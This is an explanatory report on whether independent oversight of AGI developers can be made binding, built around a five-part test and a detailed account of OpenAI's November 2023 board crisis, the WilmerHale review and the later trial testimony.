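# Can independent oversight of AGI developers be made binding? OpenAI's 2023 board crisis and other attempts

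## What binding oversight means

Oversight of an AGI developer is binding when the company must follow the overseer's decisions even if its managers disagree. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Companies trying to build it have created boards, trusts and committees to restrain themselves, and some have invited outsiders to check their work. These arrangements are binding only if something can make the company stop when the overseer tells it to.

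Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, became publicly traded on 19 November 2026. This gave investors a reason to ask who could say no if its commercial interests conflicted with its stated mission, a question Stokel-Walker (2026) raised in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Anthropic's prospectus was unclear about who makes the final decision on releasing a powerful but risky model.

### Developers, overseers and independence

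OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In this report, an AGI developer is any company whose stated aim is to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Lawmakers mostly write about "frontier developers" instead, and definitions of that term vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Under this definition, a frontier developer is a company that trains such a system or significantly extends what it can do, but not one that only builds products on another company's model. Although the first term depends on a company's aims and the second on its systems' performance, the two groups overlap heavily.

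Oversight means that someone other than the managers examines what the company does and has some means of correcting it. The overseer may be a director, a trustee, an auditor or a government agency. The usual argument for oversight is that developers have a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues write that developers compete on capability and speed while also judging when their own systems are too dangerous to release, and that safety staff can come under pressure to sign off early.

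An overseer is independent when the people it oversees do not choose, pay or reward it and cannot remove it. Few arrangements fully meet that standard. For auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and its auditors. They also want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

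Formal arrangements of this kind are still uncommon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve AI companies on their safety frameworks, the written policies that set out which safeguards a developer will apply to which dangerous capabilities. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% on having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores reflect what the companies had documented, so they would miss good unwritten practices and count a committee that looked impressive on paper whether or not it was effective.

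### A test in five parts

In this report, oversight counts as binding when it meets five conditions. This test is the report's own way of organizing the material, and no court or statute applies it.

Most of the examples below come from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement OpenAI signed with the state's chief law officer when it reorganised its business in October 2025. Under the new structure, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit's board, oversees the company's safety practices.

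1. The overseer can see what matters. The committee's chair may attend every board meeting of the for-profit company and receives the information that its directors regularly receive.
2. The overseer can decide, and can decide to stop. The committee may halt the release of a model even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
3. The overseer is independent in appointment, pay and removal. The committee's chair, for instance, may not sit on the for-profit company's board.
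4. An outside party enforces the overseer's decisions. California's attorney general can take a dispute under the agreement to a court in San Francisco.
5. The company cannot cheaply change the arrangement or leave it, a property known as entrenchment. The agreement ends only if OpenAI and the attorney general both consent in writing.

The examples given for each part do not establish that OpenAI's committee passes. On independence, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI's companies are legally based, set a similar condition. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit had to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board, including the committee's chair. The other directors may sit on both boards, and many do.

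Entrenchment is also a matter of degree. OpenAI's nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a change to the company's mission. This gives the attorney general time to object, but not a veto. The nonprofit controls the company only while it holds a special class of shares, and the nonprofit's own board decides whether to give them up.

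An oversight arrangement can meet some of the five conditions without meeting the others. Outside evaluators who test a model before release may learn a good deal about it, which meets part of the first condition, without having any right to decide whether it is released. Developers usually give them access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, as Brundage and colleagues note, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A regulator with the power to ban a release but no technical staff would seldom know when to use that power.

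### Formal and practical power

Formal power is what the charter, the contracts and the law allow a person or body to do. Practical power belongs to those whose cooperation the company cannot do without. Different people or bodies often hold the two kinds of power, for at least two reasons.

One is information. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and use a simple model to show how a superior can hold the first without the second. Take the superior to be a board and the subordinate to be its management. They must choose among several projects, and at the start neither knows what any project is worth. The board learns the payoffs with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises with its effort. Management learns them with probability e. An informed board picks the project it likes best,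 which is worth B to it. An uninformed board accepts whatever an informed management proposes, and that is worth only αB to the board on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the two sides want the same thing. The board's expected payoff is:

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

The middle term covers the cases in which management really decides. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the board learns enough to judge 20% of proposals and management is informed 90% of the time. Management then chooses the project in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9), although the board could lawfully overrule it every time. The board isn't being careless when it approves proposals it can't judge, because as long as α is above zero, approving an informed proposal is better than picking a project blind.

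Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate gains more control when the superior is overloaded or decisions are urgent. Both conditions could easily affect a committee that reviews AI models shortly before release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, points out that the Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time board members, and found no public evidence that it has its own staff. But the group also reports that Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback. So the committee has used its formal power, though the public does not know what prompted those delays. Stokel-Walker notes that OpenAI's chief executive, or a person he designates, ordinarily makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

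The other reason is that an AI company depends on employees who can quit and suppliers who can withdraw, whereas the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's basic model never has cause to quit. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, uses the word "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who hold a stake in the company's future profits and also provide something it cannot easily replace. At OpenAI these were its researchers and Microsoft, which supplied both capital and computing power. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse the company's work. Fortune (2023) similarly wrote that investors in general had little formal say in how OpenAI was governed but a great deal of informal say because they provided the money.

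The chapter's main criticism is that AI companies built defences against shareholders, who posed little threat, but left themselves open to staff and suppliers, who share the shareholders' interest in profit and have far more leverage. The chapter applies this, openly as speculation, to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. The general point does not depend on that case, because engineers can still leave even if a court orders the company to respect its overseer's decision.

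### Boards, charities and public benefit corporations

Formal power over a company normally starts with its board of directors, which oversees the managers and can hire or dismiss the chief executive. In an ordinary American corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires them to keep their own interests out of the decision. Shareholders try to enforce these duties through votes and lawsuits, but the lawsuits are hard to win because, under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest.

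A nonprofit corporation also has a board, but it has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to the charity's purpose. OpenAI's founders started with this form partly to avoid a duty to maximise profit. But without shareholders, a nonprofit lacks the people who would ordinarily sue a board that neglects its duties.

A charity's beneficiaries are the public at large, but an individual member of the public generally lacks standing, the right to bring a case. Common-law courts therefore gave the attorney general the job of representing the public, according to The ALI Adviser, a publication of the American Law Institute. If a trustee takes money meant for poor children's scholarships, for example, only the state attorney general can pursue the trustee in most states (National Association of Attorneys General, 2021). The main exception is that a charity's own directors or trustees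 can also sue.

An attorney general's power over charities has limits too. The ALI Adviser adds that attorneys general cannot substitute their judgment for the directors' on matters within the directors' discretion, including some operational decisions. An attorney general who believes that directors pursued their mission honestly but misjudged a model's risks has a much weaker case than one who believes that they abandoned it.

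Private lawsuits have not so far filled this gap. Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, sued the company for breach of charitable trust, claiming that it had violated its nonprofit structure by becoming a for-profit business. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 a jury in Oakland found he had missed the three-year filing deadline, and the court dismissed his claims as a result. Nobody ruled on the merits, so the case does not settle whether a donor who sued in time could have won.

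A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's commercial business and Anthropic are both PBCs. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. However, the directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of that benefit. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares may sue over the balance. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For a company worth $100 billion, listing would therefore lower the threshold from $2 billion of shares to $2 million.

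A shareholder who clears that bar must still get past a safe harbour in the statute, which protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed and disinterested and if some person of sound judgment would approve it. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), shareholders challenged the directors' conduct in the sale of a PBC, and the Delaware Court of Chancery held that they had not pleaded enough to get past the safe harbour. The court also concluded that PBC directors who sell control, unlike directors of an ordinary company, do not have to seek the best price reasonably available. It left open how strictly judges should review such a sale. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) notes that the court also suggested the directors'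 process would have survived stricter review.

PBC status thus allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but the same safe harbour also covers directors who put profit ahead of safety. A company can set a stricter rule in its own certificate of incorporation. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This requirement does not give the public a right to sue the directors.

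### Four positions

People take four positions on whether and how to bind AGI developers. Some think developers can bind themselves through their own charters by giving independent people power over the board, as Anthropic has done with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Others would rely on outside evaluators whom the companies admit by agreement. They argue that evaluators can start work now and that their practice can shape what regulators are later able to demand, as Brundage and colleagues argue of early norms on access and disclosure. A third group argues that only law can bind, since a company can amend its charter or let an agreement lapse but cannot release itself from a statute. A fourth group thinks oversight should not become binding yet, because governments and companies would be fixing rules and handing out powers to stop development before anyone knows which of them reduce the danger.

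## OpenAI's board in November 2023

People on all sides of this question cite OpenAI's 2023 board crisis. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Late the following Tuesday, it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him gave up their seats. The directors had the legal authority to dismiss him. Several people involved have since described the episode under oath.

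### The structure the board sat on

Altman, Elon Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI said that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It also promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it.

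By 2019 OpenAI believed that it needed more capital than it could raise in donations. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* describes its solution, a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit. Investors and employees could share in the company's profits up to a fixed cap, and the rest would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment. Altman said in 2020 that a company that built AGI might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", meaning all the wealth that anyone could ever reach, and he didn't think that one group of investors should have it.

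OpenAI warned investors that, under the for-profit company's operating agreement, the company's duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit, and that it might never make one. It advised them to think of their money as something like a donation. Microsoft invested anyway, starting in 2019. By the time of the crisis it had committed $13 billion (Fortune, 2024), but it had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

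No shareholder elected the directors. The board chose its own members and could remove them by majority vote. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit's board as the governing body for all of the company's activities, and added that most directors were independent and that the independent ones held no equity. The board therefore had the authority to act, but its members later complained mostly about access to important information, which is the first condition of binding oversight.

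### Six directors

Six people sat on the board on the morning of 17 November.

| Director | Position | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Returned as chief executive; rejoined the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI and chair of the board | Returned to the company without a board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Left the board, and left the company in 2024 |
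| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Left the board |

The board had started 2023 with nine members. Reid Hoffman (a venture capitalist), Shivon Zilis (an executive at Musk's company Neuralink) and Will Hurd (a former congressman running for president) left during the year, and the board had not replaced them.

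These departures cut the board from nine members to six, which lowered a majority from five votes to four. The three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, needed only one more vote, and Sutskever supplied it. He testified in October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but he rejected the word "planning" because removal had not seemed feasible until the other directors left.

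### 17 to 22 November 2023

Brockman posted his version of Friday's events on X that night. He wrote that Sutskever had texted Altman on Thursday evening to arrange a video call for noon the next day. Every director except Brockman was on the call, and Sutskever told Altman that the board was firing him and would announce it very soon. About twenty minutes later, Sutskever told Brockman that he was losing his board seat. As far as Brockman knew, the only senior manager with advance notice was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had found out on Thursday night.

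OpenAI announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in doing its job, but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. The board wanted Brockman to stay on as an employee, but he quit later that afternoon (TheWrap, *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*). Microsoft first responded with an emailed statement, quoted by O'Brien (2023), that stressed its long-term partnership with OpenAI and its commitment to Murati and her team.

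Over the weekend OpenAI's executives pressed the board to reverse its decision. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which they told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. The mission was that AGI should benefit humanity, and OpenAI had written in its Charter that it would count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others achieve that. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no.

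On Sunday 19 November Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate his return, but the talks failed. The board then looked outside the company for a second interim chief executive. Search Engine Journal's running log of the crisis includes a report that a former chief executive of GitHub, the software-hosting company, turned the job down. Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, accepted it. Jurors in the trial of Musk's suit later saw texts that Murati and Altman exchanged during the crisis. When Altman asked whether things were "directionally good or bad", Murati answered, "Sam this is very bad" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). In another text she told him that his replacement would be a "rando Twitch guy" (Big Technology, *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*).

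Late on Sunday night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman. Good Morning America reported that they would lead a new artificial intelligence department.

On Monday OpenAI's employees published a letter calling on the whole board to reinstate Altman and Brockman and resign. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had a job for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, according to press reports at the time. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had told Altman of his dismissal three days earlier. Sutskever testified in 2026 that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien wrote.

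Many of those who signed also had money at stake. Before the dismissal, OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The crisis put the sale in doubt.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return. It was already Wednesday on the east coast, so some accounts date the return to 22 November. Altman became chief executive again, but neither he nor Brockman regained his board seat. According to press reports, Altman also accepted an internal investigation into the events that led to his dismissal. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director. On 29 November OpenAI announced that Microsoft would also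 get a non-voting observer on the board.

### Sutskever's memo

The directors' evidence against Altman came largely from two of his senior colleagues. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that Toner, in video testimony for the 2026 trial, said a starting point was Sutskever confiding his concerns to her. Sutskever talked to all three independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots, and Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. In its opening sentence, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever told Musk's lawyer that he had thought terminating Altman was the appropriate response.

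Sutskever sent his memo about Altman only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, as a disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman knew about the discussions with the directors, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman, which has not become public.

Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. They included texts between Altman and Brockman and Murati's review of Altman. Some of the episodes in the memo concerned deception and others bad management. In one, Sutskever said, Altman told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. In another, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought that these conditions were unfair and that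 Altman should have refused them outright, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them.

OpenAI's lawyer spent much of her time questioning Sutskever about what he had not checked. His memo included a claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has publicly denied that the firm fired Altman. Sutskever also didn't speak to several other people named in the memo, and said it hadn't occurred to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to two senior researchers, but did not know whether they had. He told the lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that secondhand knowledge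 should lead to further investigation.

He said the process before the dismissal was rushed, and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. He thought neither Toner nor McCauley had attended every board meeting in person.

Sutskever repeated the central accusation at the trial in May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. His deposition supports a narrower claim. He said there that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and he could not remember when the directors asked for the memo.

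His evidence deserves some weight because it was against his own interests to make OpenAI's chief executive look dishonest. When he gave his deposition, he still had a financial interest in the company, which had grown in value since he left, and he believed the company was probably paying his lawyers. But he can vouch only for what he saw himself, and much of the memo repeated what Murati had told him.

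### The directors' reasons

For months the directors gave no detailed public explanation. In December 2023 Toner told the Wall Street Journal that their goal had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", as Fortune (2023) reported. She also accused the company of an "intimidation tactic" during the crisis. She said a lawyer for OpenAI had argued that the directors would breach their fiduciary duties if they did not resign and the company fell apart. Toner answered that OpenAI was a nonprofit and its mission came first.

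Helen Toner was more specific in a May 2024 interview on the TED AI Show, a podcast. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright, and that all four directors who fired him had stopped believing what he told them (Hetzner (2024), *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* checks her claims one by one and counts five examples in support.

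The best-known example is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner said that nobody told the board in advance, and that she and others learned of it on Twitter. She presumably meant the outside directors, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board and worked at OpenAI. Zilis, who was still a director at the time, supported her account at the trial. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release that came with no communication to it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk and has four children with him. But her account is similar to Toner's, even though the two former directors were on different sides of the company's later quarrels.

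Toner also cited the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. She said Altman legally owned the fund and did not tell the board, while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said the ownership was temporary and Altman had no personal financial stake in the fund, which answers the suspicion that he profited but not the complaint that he failed to tell the board. The company transferred control of the fund away from him in 2024.

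Toner also had a dispute with Altman over her own seat. In October 2023 she published a research paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic on one point. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Sutskever, one of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman weeks later, had also objected to the paper. He testified that he found it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it. He discussed with Altman asking Toner to leave the board, and at one point supported the idea.

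In March 2024 Altman expressed regret about how he had treated a former board member who he believed was harming OpenAI, saying he should have handled the matter "with more grace and care" (Techlife News, *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation*, 2024). But on the witness stand in May 2026 he disagreed with testimony that depicted him as dishonest, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

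By then the jurors had heard the opposite from several people who had worked with Altman. In a recording, Toner said that the dismissal had no single cause, and described a "pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) describes another recording, in which a former director who had voted to remove Altman blamed him for a "toxic culture of lying". The jury didn't have to decide whom to believe, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

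Toner's account has stayed broadly the same since. She told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the directors had not received the information they needed to do their job, and that they could not do it without trusting the chief executive. In November 2026, Nilay Patel of The Verge asked her whether she would make the same decision again. She answered "of course" and said that the directors had known it would be painful, Infobae reported. They may not have expected the company to come close to collapse, however.

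### The WilmerHale review

The investigation that Altman had accepted began on 8 December 2023, when a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale. Taylor and Summers, the two new directors, ran the committee. They asked the firm to review the events around Altman's dismissal as chief executive and his and Brockman's removal from the board. WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and held "dozens" of interviews, including with former directors, OpenAI executives and the old board's advisers. OpenAI has never given an exact number.

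OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings on 8 March 2024 but, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, not the report itself. According to the summary, a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman had caused his dismissal. WilmerHale found that the directors had not dismissed him because they thought OpenAI's products were unsafe or insecure, or that the company was moving too fast. Its finances and what it had told investors, customers and business partners were not the reason either.

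WilmerHale criticised the directors for dismissing Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. It found that they had believed removing him would ease internal management problems and had not anticipated that it would destabilise the company. This closely fits Sutskever's testimony the following year that he had not expected employees to cheer at the dismissal, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way.

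WilmerHale concluded that the board's statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" its decision and its reasons. This confirms that the directors really believed Altman had not been candid with them, but does not establish whether they were right. The firm also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". A board may dismiss a chief executive even when it is not obliged to, so this leaves open whether the dismissal was a good decision.

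On the committee's recommendation, the new board endorsed the rehiring, declared full confidence in Altman and Brockman and returned Altman to the board. It also elected three more directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. In a joint statement, Toner and McCauley wished the new board well but said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

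The review was only partly independent. The members of the committee that hired WilmerHale had joined the board as part of the deal for Altman's return, and OpenAI controlled what the public learned of the results. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence, though he felt too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity. These limits don't make the findings wrong, but outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the testimony, or what it concluded about particular accusations of lying, because OpenAI has not released its report.

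### Points still in dispute

Participants still disagree about how much safety influenced the decision. Taylor told reporters in 2024 that the matter was "simply a breakdown in trust". Toner has never claimed that a dangerous new model prompted the vote. In *Helen Toner*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, she called reports that a research breakthrough known as Q* had influenced it "totally false". But she said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes.

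Murati's testimony gives an example of what such a complaint might involve, although it concerns what Altman told her, not the board. She said under oath that he had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip review by an internal safety board, and that he was not telling the truth, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Sutskever had included the episode in his memo, relying on Murati, but admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it.

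If Murati is right, trust and safety are harder to separate than OpenAI's summary suggests. A board can be satisfied that a model is safe and still conclude that it can't rely on what the chief executive tells his colleagues about safety reviews. WilmerHale's finding rules out a dispute over whether a product was dangerous, but not one over honesty about how OpenAI checked for danger.

Murati's aims are also unclear. Sutskever testified that he and she had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", and she supplied most of his evidence. She told the court that Altman had been deceptive at times and had sown distrust among executives by "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive, and that after the dismissal she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because OpenAI was "at catastrophic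 risk of falling apart". She might have wanted the board to restrain Altman without dismissing him, or changed her mind when she saw the consequences, and her published testimony is consistent with both explanations.

The last dispute concerns Anthropic. Sutskever testified that on the weekend after the dismissal, probably Saturday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Press reports in November 2023 said the board had approached Anthropic. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Anthropic's leaders were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but he said the other directors were much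 more supportive, and Toner seemed to him the most supportive.

OpenAI's lawyer also asked Sutskever questions that could suggest a conflict of interest. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and about one of its leaders, Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Sutskever knew only vaguely of Toner's connection with Open Philanthropy, and nothing in his testimony shows that it affected her vote. The merger proposal also has an innocent explanation, since OpenAI had promised in its Charter to help a safety-conscious rival. But the promise applied only if the rival was close to building AGI, and nothing in Sutskever's account indicates that the directors had decided Anthropic was.

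## Why the board's decision was reversed

The directors had the votes and the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but their decision was reversed. Participants and legal scholars have offered four explanations. Some blame the way the directors carried out the dismissal. Others blame a structure that kept the board poorly informed and gave it few other ways to act. Several legal scholars point to the money that employees and Microsoft had at stake. A fourth view is that the board was wrong and the staff helped OpenAI by making it back down. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different expectations about what would happen if another board tried to dismiss its chief executive.

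### Poor execution

At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Nadella testified that he had no warning of the dismissal and thought a director should have called OpenAI's "largest investor and strategic partner" first, Courthouse News reported. When he asked the directors for specifics, he got no clear answers, and he guessed that "jealousies" might be involved. He called it "amateur city". Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, cite a press report that Microsoft learned of the decision only a few minutes before the public did, although it owned 49% of OpenAI's for-profit company.

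Employees also complained about the process, telling the directors in their open letter that the way the board had dismissed Altman "has jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company".

The board named a successor without making sure that she would defend its decision. On 16 November the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati interim chief executive, according to The Verge (2026). Toner testified that Murati's concerns had strengthened the board's own, but by Monday Murati had signed the letter calling for the directors to resign.

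The directors had a reason for secrecy before the dismissal, because a warning to Microsoft or the staff could easily have reached Altman. That reason no longer applied once Altman knew, but the directors still gave no examples over the next four days. They may have held back because most of the written evidence came from Murati, and publishing it would have exposed her.

Meanwhile, McCauley testified, the board heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). The directors answered on Sunday with a memo to employees that didn't explain what Altman had done. Fried and Reiter recount that it described the dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission".

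It is less clear that the lack of notice turned Microsoft against the board. Microsoft's first public statement, on Friday, supported Murati and the partnership. Privately, the company was soon pressing for Altman's return, but Nadella's testimony suggests that by then he was most worried about losing the staff.

### Dependence on management

Toner and McCauley put more weight on what the board could not find out. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed" (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). McCauley described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit company, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

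The board could overrule Altman on any decision, but it relied on him and his staff to tell it what decisions were being made. Aghion and Tirole modelled this problem.

The same dependence helps explain why the directors chose such a drastic step. An order to get their approval before every major release, for example, would have worked only if Altman reported releases to them honestly, and they no longer trusted him to do so. A board can replace a chief executive without his or her cooperation, which most of its other instructions would require.

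Still, once Sutskever had joined them, the directors could have used their majority to fill the empty seats or hire outside investigators before deciding anything. The WilmerHale review later criticised them for acting without a full inquiry. The directors might reply that Altman would have noticed an inquiry and organised against it, which is plausible given how quickly he organised afterwards.

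The board's dependence on management for information also can't fully explain the reversal. Directors of ordinary companies get most of their information from managers too, and they dismiss chief executives without nearly the whole workforce threatening to leave. Poor information may explain why OpenAI's directors waited so long and then had a thin, largely second-hand case, but it doesn't explain why their decision lasted only five days.

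### Staff equity and Microsoft's leverage

According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, that something was money. The title comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used "amoral drift" to describe how listed companies abandon their principles. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by dropping a costly principle. Small shareholders know that their individual votes won't decide the outcome, so even those who care about the principle sell. Boards that want to keep control anticipate this and drop the principle themselves.

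The nonprofit controlled OpenAI, so nobody could take it over in this way. According to the chapter, the "superstakeholders", OpenAI's employees and Microsoft, pushed it in the same direction by other means.

Large sums were at stake. During the crisis, outside investors were pulling out of the planned purchase of employees' shares and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. When the sale closed in February 2024, it valued the company at $80 billion, according to the chapter, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Hwang and Lund (2025), two law professors writing in the Columbia Law Review, cite an estimate that Microsoft could recover its investment and then collect $92 billion in profits before reaching its cap.

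Microsoft also had practical leverage. Much of its investment reportedly took the form of credits for its own cloud computing service. It held a licence to OpenAI's technology short of AGI, so employees who moved to Microsoft might have been able to continue much of their work. Nadella testified that a mass departure "would have been bad for OpenAI, and obviously bad for Microsoft" (The American Bazaar (2026)).

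Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir, whom Fried and Reiter quote, write that public-interest directors usually lack shareholder backing or financial leverage, "rendering their influence largely symbolic".

The best evidence against the money explanation comes from Sutskever, though he is hardly a typical employee. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Musk's lawyer asked whether he had worried about losing his equity that weekend, and he answered, "I was not concerned". Sutskever's lawyer told him not to say what it was worth. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported that at the trial he estimated his stake at about $7 billion and said he had once turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI. His denial is believable because he had already given up a large salary for the company's mission, even though few people would admit under oath to having switched sides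 for money.

Threatening to leave was also an odd way for employees to protect their OpenAI shares, because it could work only if the board gave in. If they had moved to Microsoft, they would have left behind a company that was falling apart, and their shares might have become worthless.

### The view that the board was wrong

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors during the crisis, "It cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". Hwang and Lund have since turned this view into a theory. They argue that employees who believe in a nonprofit business's purpose can keep its managers in check, as shareholders normally do elsewhere. This is their reply to critics who say that nobody will do so without shareholders. At OpenAI, they say, committed employees "served as a check against misguided board action".

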